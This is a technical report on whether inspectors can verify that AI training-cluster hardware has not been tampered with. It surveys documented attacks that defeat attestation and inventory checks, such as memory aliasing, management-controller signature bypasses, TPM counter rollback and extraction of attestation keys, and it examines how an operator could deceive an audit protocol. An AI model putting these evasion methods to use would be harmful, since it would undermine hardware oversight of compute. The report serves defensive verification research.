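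| Job | Tools |
|---|---|
| Checking certificates and parts | NSA's open-source HIRS, and tools from Dell, HPE and Intel |
| Checking firmware | A scanner from the security company Eclypsium, and HP's built-in protection |
| Checking drives | Seagate's interfaces for authenticating a drive and attesting its firmware |
| Collecting and following up alerts | IBM's QRadar and the Archer risk-management suite |

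The demonstration's three scenarios were creating the signed records, checking a machine on delivery, and checking machines in use. The organisation periodically repeats the comparison on machines in use and sends the results to the monitoring system. The researchers used this process to look for unauthorised part swaps and changed firmware. The guide's illustrations show a security event from its appearance on a dashboard to its remediation.

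Diamond and colleagues acknowledge that this was a prototype. Some of the software was proof-of-concept work not sold at the time, and they recommend trying it in a test environment and expecting "gaps and challenges". The step-by-step diagrams for machines in use cover only laptops, while those for servers cover the check on delivery. The equipment list includes no AI accelerators. The demonstration is good evidence that certificates, firmware checks and alerts can work together on ordinary computers, but much weaker evidence that they can do so on a cluster of 12,500 training nodes.

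Standards have since moved closer to what such a cluster would need. In January 2026 the Trusted Computing Group also published requirements for the certificates and firmware reference values that makers should supply with PCs and servers. The requirements replaced a specification that covered only PCs, adding servers, components and optional records from resellers. They don't define the software that does the checking.

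NSA's *Which Spec Version?* recommends the version 2 platform certificate format for new work and warns that converting a certificate for an older verifier can lose information, because some details have no exact equivalent in older formats. Yet the agency's tool still produces version 1.1 certificates by default, according to NSA's *paccor*. The choice of version also affects how long the signatures will remain secure. For version 2.1, the agency's documentation lists a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, but for version 1.1 it lists only RSA, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Since the Trusted Computing Group doesn't expect a platform certificate to expire during a machine's normal life, an operator who signs with RSA today may have to replace those signatures while the nodes are still running.

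## How can an altered machine still pass these checks?

A verifier can have a signed, up-to-date record and still accept an altered machine. The data it compares with the record come from the machine itself, so an attacker can make a part report false data, tamper with the controller that collects the inventory, or misuse the key that signs the report. Some alterations can pass without any false data. An added circuit may not appear in any list, and a chip altered at the factory will match any baseline taken afterwards.

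### Memory that reports a false size

The 32 memory modules in the example node can't sign anything. The small chip that identifies each one also stores its capacity, and the server normally accepts whatever it reads there. In December 2024, researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham demonstrated BadRAM, an attack that exploits this by making a module report twice its real capacity.

The processor then uses addresses for memory that doesn't exist, each of which leads to the same physical location as a genuine address. Someone who can't access protected data at the genuine address can reach it through the duplicate. SecurityWeek reported that less than $10 of equipment was enough to defeat SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for shielding a virtual machine from whoever runs the server. It also reported that the attack affected SEV-SNP's attestation, which means that false data from a part that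 signs nothing undermined the signed reports of another part.

According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, the attack requires physical access, control of the operating system on a server whose memory modules don't lock their stored data, or control over firmware updates. An interceptor has physical access briefly, and an operator has it permanently.

AMD's fix for two generations of its server processors is firmware that checks for duplicate addresses at start-up. If it finds none, the processor sets a bit in its signed attestation report, which a remote verifier can require. AMD also recommends memory modules that lock their stored data. Supermicro, a large server maker, added the fix to the firmware of its affected boards.

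A check at start-up can't detect duplicates that appear later. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a follow-up attack, Battering RAM, in which a cheap circuit between the module and the processor creates the duplicates while the machine is running. An Intel design described in *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) could detect some of these as they occur. It uses a spare bit beside each piece of stored data to mark whether protected software wrote it. If protected software later reads data without that mark, the processor treats this as a sign of an attack.

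Neither defence checks the serial number, which is stored in the same small chip as the capacity. An attacker who can rewrite one can probably rewrite the other and give a replacement module the old module's identity. The attacker may not have to open the server. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) reported that the firmware of two older HPE management controllers sets the access level required to permanently change a memory module's identity at the lowest level of ordinary user account. Moore took these levels from the firmware and cautions that devices may not enforce them.

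### Keys and hidden values

*SecDDR* (2022) proposes device keys for memory too. Each memory module would have a secret key that never leaves one of its chips, and the memory maker or a third party would certify the matching public key. The processor would confirm each module's identity at start-up before using it. The processor's own remote attestation would not change, so an inspector would presumably have to infer from the processor's report that the modules had passed.

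In August 2015, Dell's engineers proposed a simpler check that uses a "security seed", a value that the maker writes at a random location in a part's own memory (Treweek, Dumas and Silveira, 2017, *Systems and methods for detecting tampering of an information handling system*). The machine's stored fingerprint records the location and the expected value. A program in read-only memory later reads that location and raises an alert if the value is different. The program can run at the first start after delivery, at every start, or on a schedule such as daily or weekly.

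If the thief reprogrammed the replacement for accelerator 6 to report serial number 700416, the ordinary inventory would match. A check that uses a seed would still fail, because the replacement has nothing at the hidden location. This method requires no cryptographic hardware in the part, only memory that the checking program can read.

But the fingerprint that records the seed travels with the machine, so anyone who can read the fingerprint can learn the seed. The filing suggests encrypting the fingerprint with the maker's private key so that the program can decrypt it with the public one, but anyone else with the public key could decrypt it too. An attacker could also copy the original part's entire memory, including the seed, without knowing where the seed is stored. A device key avoids both weaknesses because it never leaves the part.

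Treweek and colleagues would also let the owner create a new fingerprint after an authorised change, which gives the operator the same control over the baseline as in the 2014 filing.

### Flaws in management controllers

For parts without keys, the inventory depends on the management controller, as NCC Group found with Dell's product. Controllers check the maker's signature on new firmware before installing it, to keep out an attacker's code.

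Researchers repeatedly defeated the firmware signature check on some Supermicro boards within a year. Ivanov (2026) explains the common cause in *Have you patched?*, an account from the security company Binarly. Each firmware file includes a table of its own regions, and the controller uses this table to decide what the signature has to cover. The controller didn't check the table properly, so a file with altered code could still pass using a genuine Supermicro signature.

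The first of these flaws became public in January 2025. Binarly found a way around the fix and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products, and both were disclosed that September. Binarly then found ways around the fixes for those two, and one of these new attacks worked whether or not the board's hardware root-of-trust feature was on. Supermicro released patches in January 2026. After reviewing the code, Ivanov concluded that the patches resolve the problem and block a return to the flawed versions.

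Ivanov was still concerned that Supermicro was signing with the same keys as before. Another concern was that, on one of the two boards examined, the new checks also run in the controller's ordinary operating system, where an attacker who already has full control could bypass them. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026), the public record for one of the January flaws, rates the flaw's technical impact as "total" but lists no known exploitation at that time.

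Supermicro disclosed another flaw in June 2026. Staff at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, had found it while testing their own defences. Supermicro said that someone with administrator rights could use the flaw to run their own commands on the controller and possibly compromise it permanently. Supermicro listed corrected firmware for 23 boards and said it knew of no malicious use.

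These Supermicro attacks require administrator access. That makes them harder for strangers on the network to carry out, but not for the operator an outside inspector suspects, who is the administrator. Outsiders have also exploited other controller flaws. SecurityWeek reported a warning from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that attackers had used a flaw in AMI's controller firmware to take over machines.

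There are probably many more flaws to find. Moore's team relied heavily on language models to examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, and confirmed 123 findings. They also point out that reinstalling the host's operating system leaves the controller untouched, and that a firmware upgrade may not remove an implant. One discovered on HPE controllers in 2021 faked the upgrade and stayed in place.

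The verifier can limit the damage from a compromised controller by getting evidence about the accelerators from the accelerators themselves, because the controller can't sign their reports. The controller could still report false serial numbers for the board and the memory modules.

### Counters that go backwards

Boot counters can have similar weaknesses. Many PCs run the TPM as firmware inside the processor instead of on a separate chip. This kind of TPM stores its permanent data, encrypted, on the same flash chip as the machine's other firmware. Someone with physical access can't read the data but might be able to replace it with an older copy. Newer flash chips contain protected counters that are supposed to only go up, so that the old copy can be detected.

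Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, published the first practical study of these counters in shipping machines. They found two serious flaws:

- Flash chips from Winbond, which has over a quarter of the market for this type of memory, leak a secret key when someone disturbs their power supply. With the key, an attacker can forge counter values.
- AMD's processors don't check that the counter really went up, so a device on the wires can suppress the increase unnoticed.

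Two AMD desktops whose flash chips lacked such counters appeared to have no protection. Restoring old data alone failed on every Intel machine in the study, but a forged counter defeated the protection on an Intel laptop.

The researchers used these flaws to reset the TPM's count of wrong PIN attempts, which let them find a four-digit Windows PIN in at most 40 hours instead of 69 days. They did not test whether the flaws also affect the reset count, which a verifier would use to detect extra starts. But the TPM must store that count permanently too, so restoring old data would probably return it to its earlier value. An interceptor could then start the machine, restore the data and ship it with the count that the buyer expects.

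The result may not apply to training nodes, because Werling and colleagues tested laptops and desktops, and a server's TPM is typically a separate chip with its own memory. An inspector should still find out whether a node's TPM is a separate chip before relying on its reset count. None of the affected companies has committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Microsoft responded by recommending PINs of at least six digits.

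### Circuits that no inventory lists

An implant on the wires between two chips doesn't have to respond to any query from the controller. *PA-Boot* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites a demonstration in which a device between a flash chip and the management controller changed the firmware in transit. Anyone who removed the flash chip and hashed its contents would have found nothing wrong.

Electrical measurement can reveal such a device because anything attached to a wire slightly changes how signals travel along it. The tester sends a pulse down the wire and measures how much comes back. For a small device that adds capacitance *C* to a wire of impedance *Z*, the reflected fraction of a signal at frequency *f* is roughly

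*R* ≈ π *f* *C* *Z*

A device that adds 0.1 picofarads to a 50-ohm wire reflects about 1.6% of a 1-gigahertz signal's amplitude. Instruments can measure that, but it is hard to tell whether an implant caused it. Board makers commonly allow a wire's impedance to vary by 10%, and a 55-ohm section in a 50-ohm path reflects about 4.8% even without an implant. Comparing the board with another of the same model could therefore miss the implant. The tester needs an earlier measurement of the same board, taken at a similar temperature and with the same parts attached.

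Impedance sensing applies the same idea to the wiring that supplies power. The tester measures how the power network responds across a range of frequencies, and an added chip that draws power changes the response. A sensor already on the board could in principle repeat the measurement while the machine is in service. But an authorised repair also changes the response, so the electrical baseline needs updating, like the parts list. The voltage and resistance ranges in Dell's 2014 filing have the same problem.

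X-ray inspection can show an added chip under another component or between the layers of a board. The inspector compares the image with one of a board known to be good. On a training node, metal heat sinks and many layers of copper would obscure parts of the image, and the technician would probably have to shut down the node and take it apart. None of these methods has a single detection rate, because detection depends on the size of the implant, the density of the board and the quality of the baseline.

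Zhang and colleagues say that circuit sensors and X-ray imaging require expertise and a lot of time. If scanning each node took two hours, scanning all 12,500 would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person.

PA-Boot instead aims to make the implant useless. It covers servers with several processors, where today's start-up process trusts the second processor and the link to it by default. In PA-Boot, the two processors check each other's certificates, exchange challenges and then encrypt their link. A replacement processor fails the challenge, and an implant on the link can't read the messages or change them unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof of these properties. In simulation, their implementation detected the attacks they tried and added about 5% to Linux's start-up time.

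PA-Boot protects only that link. It assumes that the first processor is genuine and does not cover devices that eavesdrop on the connection to memory.

### Stolen attestation keys

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues published an attack that uses a listening device on the memory connection of current Intel and AMD servers (*TEE.fail*, 2026). Earlier work had estimated that such equipment would cost around $170,000. Theirs was mostly second-hand and cost under $1,000, and they say a hobbyist could build it.

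The attack works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the values but can recognise repeats. The researchers used the repeats during a single signing operation to recover the secret key used to authenticate an Intel server's attestation reports. The server was fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust status.

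With that key they could sign any report. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, a forged report containing nonsensical measurements still passed at the highest level, and the attack took about 15 minutes. The attacker has to open the server and control its operating system. SecurityWeek explained that earlier attacks of this kind worked only on the previous generation of memory.

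Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's accelerator attestation while running a program without protection. They presented a report from a genuine accelerator in a different computer as their own, which didn't require extracting a key from an accelerator, and the forged processor report concealed the substitution. A verifier would have received a valid Nvidia signature on an accurate report about the wrong machine. This makes the relay problem worse, because a verifier might otherwise have used the processor's report to tie an accelerator to its node.

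Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks on the memory connection as outside the protection they promise for their products. SC Media reported that neither plans to issue a mitigation, and Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. Designs for AI verification often exclude such attacks too. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large generative models, assumes the Nvidia H100 can be trusted and doesn't cover attacks that use memory listening devices or physically swapped accelerators.

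That boundary is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company's building, but not for an inspector who distrusts the operator. O'Gara and colleagues describe a "covertly adversarial" setting, in which attackers will spend substantial resources but want to avoid being caught. Key extraction suits such attackers well because the server keeps working and every forged report has a valid signature.

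Chuang and colleagues mention one countermeasure, which is to accept reports only from specific processors in places known to be secure. An inspector with a list of these processors could at least reject reports that used a single stolen key to represent the whole cluster. The operator would then have to extract a key from every listed node. At 15 minutes each, 12,500 nodes would take 3,125 hours, or about eight weeks for a team of ten, not counting the time to open the servers. The list would make cheating slower but wouldn't prevent it, so the inspector would also need evidence that nobody had opened the servers, such as seals or camera footage.

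Some keys are vulnerable even if nobody opens the server. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret of an AMD server processor, from the generation called Milan, using software alone. Milan was the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD had designed its keys to limit the damage from old, flawed firmware. The processor starts with a root secret *S* and hashes it repeatedly, more times for older firmware. In simplified form, the secret for version *v* is

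*s*(*v*) = *H* applied 255 − *v* times to *S*

Firmware version 5 receives a secret made by hashing a starting value, *S*, 250 times, and version 6 receives one made by hashing it 249 times. An attacker who takes over version 5 can't compute version 6's secret because nobody can reverse the hash. But anyone who has *S* can compute every version's secret and sign a report for any firmware version, including one the machine isn't running.

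The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware, both of which an operator has. It begins with a flaw in start-up code that AMD can't change after manufacture. AMD published a notice about that flaw in May 2026. The company replied that it saw no need to act on the second step, which extracts the secret, because the attack depends on the earlier flaw. An inspector could reasonably reject all attestation from Milan processors.

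None of these attacks extracted an Nvidia accelerator's private key. That key remains better evidence than the host's key, though O'Gara and colleagues note that the microscopes and ion beams used to examine and alter chips are becoming cheaper.

### Chips altered before the baseline

A chip altered during design or manufacture still counts as unaltered under the definition used for a node, because it has not changed since the baseline. Even if the baseline was recorded honestly, the inspector cannot use it to determine whether the chip was sound to begin with.

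Zhang and colleagues trust the chip maker partly because an attacker at the factory can't easily target one particular finished product. That argument is weaker for AI accelerators, because a state trying to evade an agreement might be content to alter every accelerator of a certain model, or every one going to a large customer. The most demanding threat model in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) includes a state that takes part in the design and manufacture of the chips.

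An inspector could choose accelerators at random, take them apart and compare them with the design. If every accelerator has been altered, examining one is enough. If 1% have been altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no altered accelerators is about 0.99ⁿ, so the inspector must destroy 299 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The inspector must then recognise the alteration. Becker and colleagues demonstrated a change to a chip's doping that optical inspection would have missed, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the growing complexity of chips makes hidden circuits harder for defenders to find.

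### What each record can detect

The table lists the four kinds of alteration against the four kinds of record. It assumes the attacker has not also compromised the management controller or stolen a key.

| Alteration | Parts inventory | Boot counter | Boot measurements | Device attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware rewritten | No, unless it includes independently computed firmware hashes | No, beyond counting any restart | Yes for the host's main firmware, after the next start | Yes, if the part signs measurements of that firmware |
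| Part swapped for the same model | Yes, unless the new part reports the old serial number | Only as an unexpected start | Probably not | Yes, if the part has a key and the verifier saved its identity, though a relayed report can hide the swap |
| Part or circuit added | Yes for a card that identifies itself, no for a silent circuit | Only as an unexpected start | Only if the host loads code from it or records its presence | No, unless it changes something that another part measures |
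| Chip altered before the baseline | No | No | No | No |

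## How often does the hardware in a training cluster change?

A server in transit should arrive with the same parts and without having been booted. But the hardware in a working training node changes routinely, so how strongly a mismatch with its records suggests tampering depends on how often legitimate maintenance causes one.

### Five kinds of routine change

In a working cluster, technicians replace parts, parts move between nodes, administrators update firmware, nodes reboot, and operators rearrange network links. Each change disturbs different records:

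| Change | Parts inventory | Boot counter | Boot measurements | Device attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part replaced | One identity disappears and another appears | Goes up if the node was off | Probably the same for an identical model | Different identity key, if the part has one |
| Part moved between nodes | Mismatch on both nodes | Goes up on any node that was off | Probably the same | Genuine part in the wrong node |
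| Firmware updated | Changes only if it lists revisions | Usually goes up | Change if it was the host's main firmware | New measurements and sometimes new keys |
| Node rebooted | No change | Goes up | Same values, recorded afresh | No change |
| Links rearranged | No change unless it lists cables | No change | No change | Shows links to switch chips at most |

One common repair, called reseating, doesn't fit any of these rows. Many faults disappear when a technician removes a part and reconnects it, according to *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on diagnosing faulty machines. The intrusion switch and boot counter may both show that something happened, but the inventory still matches.

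### Meta's Llama 3 figures

The best-known failure counts come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 language model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Training stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for work such as firmware upgrades and configuration changes. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

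Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty accelerators caused 148 interruptions, accelerator memory caused 72, and software bugs caused 54.

Meta's list of interruptions doesn't show how many parts technicians replaced. All the accelerators work in step, so one failure can stop the whole job, and the list counts a dead chip the same way as a memory error that a restart clears. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times, but they may have replaced more than three parts, because automation can drop a faulty node from the job and leave the repair for later.

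### Rates since then

Newer reports give a wide range of rates. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 accelerators, and report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 accelerators. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the cluster-management software company Lablup, describes 17 failures in 55 days among 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Gupta, Duyck and colleagues (2026), in *From ASIC to Fleet*, give repair rates for network cards in Meta's general-purpose servers, not in training nodes.

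The table converts these figures to events per 1,000 accelerators per 30 days. Every rate except the last is a calculation from published counts.

| What was counted | Source | Hardware | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected interruptions, all causes | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | H100 | 14.2 |
| Unexpected interruptions blamed on accelerators or their memory | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | H100 | 9.1 |
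| Planned interruptions | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | H100 | 1.6 |
| Interruptions in the 32,000-accelerator job | Salpekar and colleagues | Accelerators with HBM3 memory | 8.6 |
| Unexpected reboots in the same job | Salpekar and colleagues | Accelerators with HBM3 memory | 0.5 |
| Failures at 100,000 accelerators | Salpekar and colleagues | Not specified | 24 |
| Recorded failures | Lablup | B200 | 18.4 |
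| Accelerator replacements with a known date | Lablup | B200 | 1.1 (one event) |
| Hardware failures at IBM | *ReviveMoE* | Not specified | 2.5–6.3 |
| Network-card repairs, excluding two known software and compatibility problems | Gupta and colleagues | Meta's own card | 0.2–0.9 per 1,000 servers |

The rates for the 32,000-accelerator job assume eight accelerators per server. The IBM range assumes that the percentage refers to servers of that size.

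Some of the differences reflect real improvement. Between the two Meta jobs, interruptions from faulty accelerator chips fell from about 5.0 to 0.6 per 1,000 accelerators per month. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop to work on specific faults and quick isolation of malfunctioning accelerators. Interruptions from accelerator memory changed little, from 2.4 to 2.0. Host memory caused only two interruptions in each job, so the 32 modules in the example node would seldom stop training.

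How often hardware fails also depends on its age. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on a cluster of newly introduced accelerators, the longest run of a large job before a failure rose from 24 hours in March to 80 hours in July. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a sevenfold variation over time within one cluster of 16,000 older accelerators. An inspector therefore couldn't treat one cluster's rate as normal for another.

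### How many failures end in a new part?

Many failures require no repair. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies in which restarting the job on the same hardware was enough for 22.7% of failures (across 19 large ByteDance jobs) and 73% of failures (on 256 accelerators). The remaining failures didn't all need new parts, because some hardware works again after a reset. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another deployment, where automation resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures. That figure doesn't show how many failures needed new parts either, since automated recovery may include moving the job to a spare node.

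Ten of Lablup's 17 failures had an Nvidia error code. Nvidia classifies six of these as requiring an accelerator reset, two as requiring a node reboot, and two as requiring a program restart. None of the codes directly required a new part.

The only replacement with a date did not follow an error code. The accelerator's memory had been substituting spare rows for defective ones, and the count reached 254 over about 55 days. Nvidia advises that operators can ignore errors the hardware corrects this way. The host then stopped recognising the accelerator, and the operators replaced it on 17 November 2025. An inspector who expected every genuine replacement to follow an error code would have wrongly suspected this one.

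That single event gives a rate of about one replacement per 1,000 accelerators per month. If every interruption that Meta attributed to accelerators or their memory in 2024 had led to a replacement, the rate would have been about nine per 1,000. The true rate is probably in this range, but the lower figure is very uncertain, and accelerators can also fail without interrupting a job. For the example cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the range is roughly 100 to 900 replacements a month. Even at 900, more than nine in ten nodes would finish the month with the same eight accelerators.

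Repairs probably also concentrate in a few nodes. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers. *Don't Predict, Prioritize* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2026) ranked the nodes of a production cluster by risk, and 64% of later failures occurred in the top 5%. A few nodes could therefore accumulate long chains of delta certificates while most have none.

Gupta and colleagues found that 6.7% of repairs to network cards from outside suppliers ended in a swap, compared with 2.9% for Meta's own card. When technicians tried reseating, it fixed 38.8% of cases with outside suppliers' cards and 63.2% with Meta's. However, two software and compatibility problems caused about 60% of the repairs to Meta's card, which probably lowered its share of swaps.

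### Firmware updates and reboots

A firmware release can change far more records than failures do. If an accelerator's maker released new firmware just once a year and the operator installed it everywhere, the updates would change the measurements of 83 accelerators per 1,000 in an average month. That is several times the highest failure rate in the table.

Operators seem to update more often than that. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that automated maintenance, such as firmware and operating-system upgrades, interrupted training at least once a day, although the 47 planned interruptions in 54 days average slightly less than one a day. *TrainMover* (2024) explains that specialised training hardware needs frequent bug fixes, security patches and firmware updates because it uses the latest technology.

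An update also takes time to reach a whole fleet. In Meta's general-purpose servers, new network-card firmware took about 60 days to reach 90% of machines through ordinary maintenance. A dedicated upgrade system cut that to under four weeks. During a rollout, two nodes with the same parts can have different measurements that are both correct.

Gupta and colleagues also describe an update that their monitoring missed. The cards store a second copy of the firmware on standby, but the monitoring reported only the active version. When engineers installed an urgent fix in the standby area of some cards, they couldn't see which cards had it until it became active. The team later added the standby version to its reports. An inventory that lists only active firmware would also miss an update on standby.

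Reboots are harder to count. The 38 unexpected reboots in Meta's 32,000-accelerator job don't include planned reboots or those during repairs, so the full rate must be higher than the table's 0.5. Restarts of the training job are a poor substitute for a reboot count. Lablup recorded 224 multi-node training sessions in 73 days, but starting a session doesn't normally reboot the machine. Resetting an accelerator doesn't raise the host's boot counter either, though it might raise a counter inside the accelerator.

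### Links that fail and links that move

Network links fail constantly, but they usually come back quickly. *Ordered Chaos* (2026) cites 5,000 to 60,000 of these temporary failures, or "flaps", a day in production AI clusters. A flap doesn't change any parts, so none of the records in the first table would show it.

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Microsoft deal with link flaps, in which a link briefly goes down and comes back, in their largest training clusters. Their protocol spreads data over many paths and avoids those that fail, so the operators can leave a faulty link in service while a technician repairs it. The repair may make neighbouring links flap too. The operators also rebooted four switches during one job on 75,000 accelerators. However, they set each switch's forwarding table at installation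 and generally don't change it afterwards. In such a network, an altered forwarding table would be more suspicious than a link that had gone down.

New clusters have extra link problems. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) reports that dust from a construction site can get into optical connectors, and that operators then disable the affected links. *SHIFT* (2025) cites older Alibaba data in which network cards account for 9.1% of training failures and optics for 6.7%. These are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often technicians replaced an optical module, the plug-in part that connects a fibre cable.

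Google can change the links between its TPU racks without moving a cable. The racks, each with 64 accelerators, connect through optical switches whose tiny mirrors redirect light in milliseconds, as *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) explains. Rearranging the links this way would not change a rack's parts inventory.

### When the replaceable unit is a tray

A single repair could change more hardware identities in a rack-scale system. An Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays, each with four accelerators and two host processors, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). It also has nine switch trays with two switch chips each.

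Suppose one accelerator fails and a technician replaces its whole compute tray. The rack's inventory loses six processor identities, although five of those processors still work. If the operator later repairs the tray and installs it in another rack, those five identities appear there, so one legitimate repair has caused mismatches in two racks.

It isn't clear how often operators swap a whole tray when one accelerator fails. They have a reason to swap it quickly, because one failed accelerator can impair the whole group connected to it. But they may instead repair the tray and return it to the same slot. If they usually swap the whole tray, the number of accelerator identities that change would be about four times the number of failed accelerators.

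### How different is a working cluster from a shipment?

There is strong evidence that training hardware changes more often than shipped equipment if firmware updates and restarts count as changes. If only replaced parts count, the claim is clearly true of a large cluster but much weaker for a single node, which may go many months without a new accelerator. Verification is difficult mainly because of the number of nodes.

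There is little evidence about how often parts move between nodes. *TrainMover* reports that operators often reassign servers between jobs, but a reassigned server normally keeps its parts and its place in the rack. The zero expected for a shipment is also an assumption, and resellers may add parts or test machines on the way.

### The repair path

A repair leaves a trail, though a different system may hold each part of it. A typical repair, based mainly on the process that Wen and colleagues describe at Google, goes like this:

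1. Monitoring software finds a fault and takes the node out of service. The cluster's scheduler, which assigns jobs to nodes, logs the withdrawal.
2. The node runs tests for many hours. This leaves test results and usually a maintenance ticket.
3. A technician reseats or replaces a part. An intrusion switch may log the opened lid, and a new inventory would show any new serial number.
4. The node runs the tests again. If it fails, the technician tries another repair, and each attempt may add to the boot counter.
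5. Once the node passes, the scheduler can assign work to it again and logs its return.
6. The removed part goes back to the maker, into another machine, or to be destroyed. The maker or the operator may record where it went.

Withdrawing a node from service doesn't prove that anything in it was broken. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's older research clusters ran health checks every five minutes. The clusters removed a node immediately if it had a serious fault, or after its current job finished if the fault was less serious. But Lablup found that operators also set aside nodes they only suspected of being slow. They did this by giving the node a small job of its own, so the scheduler's log would show it as busy.

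Spare nodes complicate the record further, because the list of nodes in a training job can change even when no node's parts do. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training on 60 nodes with four in reserve. When a node failed, a spare replaced it and the job was restarted. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates that larger systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cope with accelerator failures.

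Repairs can keep a faulty node out of the cluster for days. At Meta, network-card repairs took an average of about five days for the company's own card and eight for other suppliers' cards. A dishonest operator could use that time to do other work on the node and cite the existing repair ticket to explain its absence.

Tickets vary in how much they record about the repair. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance cluster where hardware faults accounted for 41% of tickets. Each ticket recorded the accelerator, the type of fault, when it occurred and sometimes when the ticket closed. Those fields would show, for example, that accelerator 3 had a memory fault in March, but not whether the technician reset, reseated or replaced it.

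Google's repair histories are more useful because they record the test data for each repair attempt, the action taken on each component and whether the next test passed. Wen and colleagues use these histories to train a model that recommends repairs. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable units, about twice as many parts as the example node, so a full inventory would be longer.

A replacement can also leave a trace by accident. After one hardware replacement on the cluster Lablup studied, nobody renewed the accelerator licences, and the affected nodes couldn't rejoin the cluster. The job needed 60 nodes, so automatic restarts failed for hours. The operators fixed this by switching to floating licences, which are presumably not tied to particular hardware. That made repairs easier but also removed a check that had revealed a changed part.

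Records are weakest for the parts that are removed. Google's histories cover the machine rather than the removed part, and they end when the machine passes its tests. Unless the part goes back to its maker, the operator may have the only record of where it went.

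## Can these records vouch for training nodes between audits?

An inspector who visits a training cluster every 90 days relies on records for the time in between, and the operator writes many of them. The inspector therefore needs evidence that the operator can't produce or edit alone and that would conflict with a false record. The calculations here use a cluster of 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 nodes, a tenth the size of the earlier example.

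### A protocol for the audit interval

Inventories, counters and signed reports could fit together in six steps:

1. At an audit, the inspector records each node's parts, firmware measurements and boot counter, along with a hash of every accelerator's public identity key. The inspector takes a copy away.
2. Before changing anything, the operator sends the inspector a signed declaration that names the node, the part and the reason.
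3. Each time a node boots, the inspector's server sends a fresh challenge, and the node and its accelerators return signed reports.
4. The inspector compares the rise in each boot counter with the declared boots.
5. The operator keeps every removed part until the inspector has examined it.
6. At the next audit, the inspector examines a random selection of nodes and removed parts.

The closest published design is in Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). It builds on a proposed AI chip in a protective enclosure, with a second processor to monitor it. The device would log when it powers on and off, and at the next inspection its owner would have to explain any time it was off. Failed devices would go to a trusted facility or similar site to be destroyed. Aarne and Petrie would also inspect devices at random, because they don't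 expect the first enclosures to withstand an attacker with unrestricted access.

### Where a lie gets through

The baseline is worthless if the operator staged it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Supermicro, who allegedly staged relabelled dummy servers in place of real ones already smuggled to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check people's credentials, test that the equipment works and look for tampered labels. They consider a signed report from a powered-on chip stronger evidence than its serial number. A working node that the operator altered before the first audit would still pass all these checks.

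In step 2, the operator can falsely report that a working accelerator has failed. But an advance declaration gives the inspector time to challenge that accelerator or send someone to watch the repair. If the operator can't predict which declarations will bring a visit, every false one risks detection. The rule needs an exception for crashes, since a node that fails overnight may reboot before anyone can declare it. The operator could report such a reboot promptly afterwards, but should still have to declare a repair before anyone opens the chassis.

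Fresh attestation fails if the operator relays the challenge to the original accelerator in another building, or signs with a key extracted from the host. Timing the answer can limit the distance over which the operator can relay the challenge. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so one extra millisecond in the round trip allows for at most about 100 kilometres of extra distance. The inspector would also need to know how long the chip takes to sign, and the method can't detect a chip that has only been moved across the corridor.

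Avellar and Grunewald estimate that timing checks for exported chips would cost under $1 million for firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for a network of servers at known locations. They report a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100. They warn that fast private links could make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

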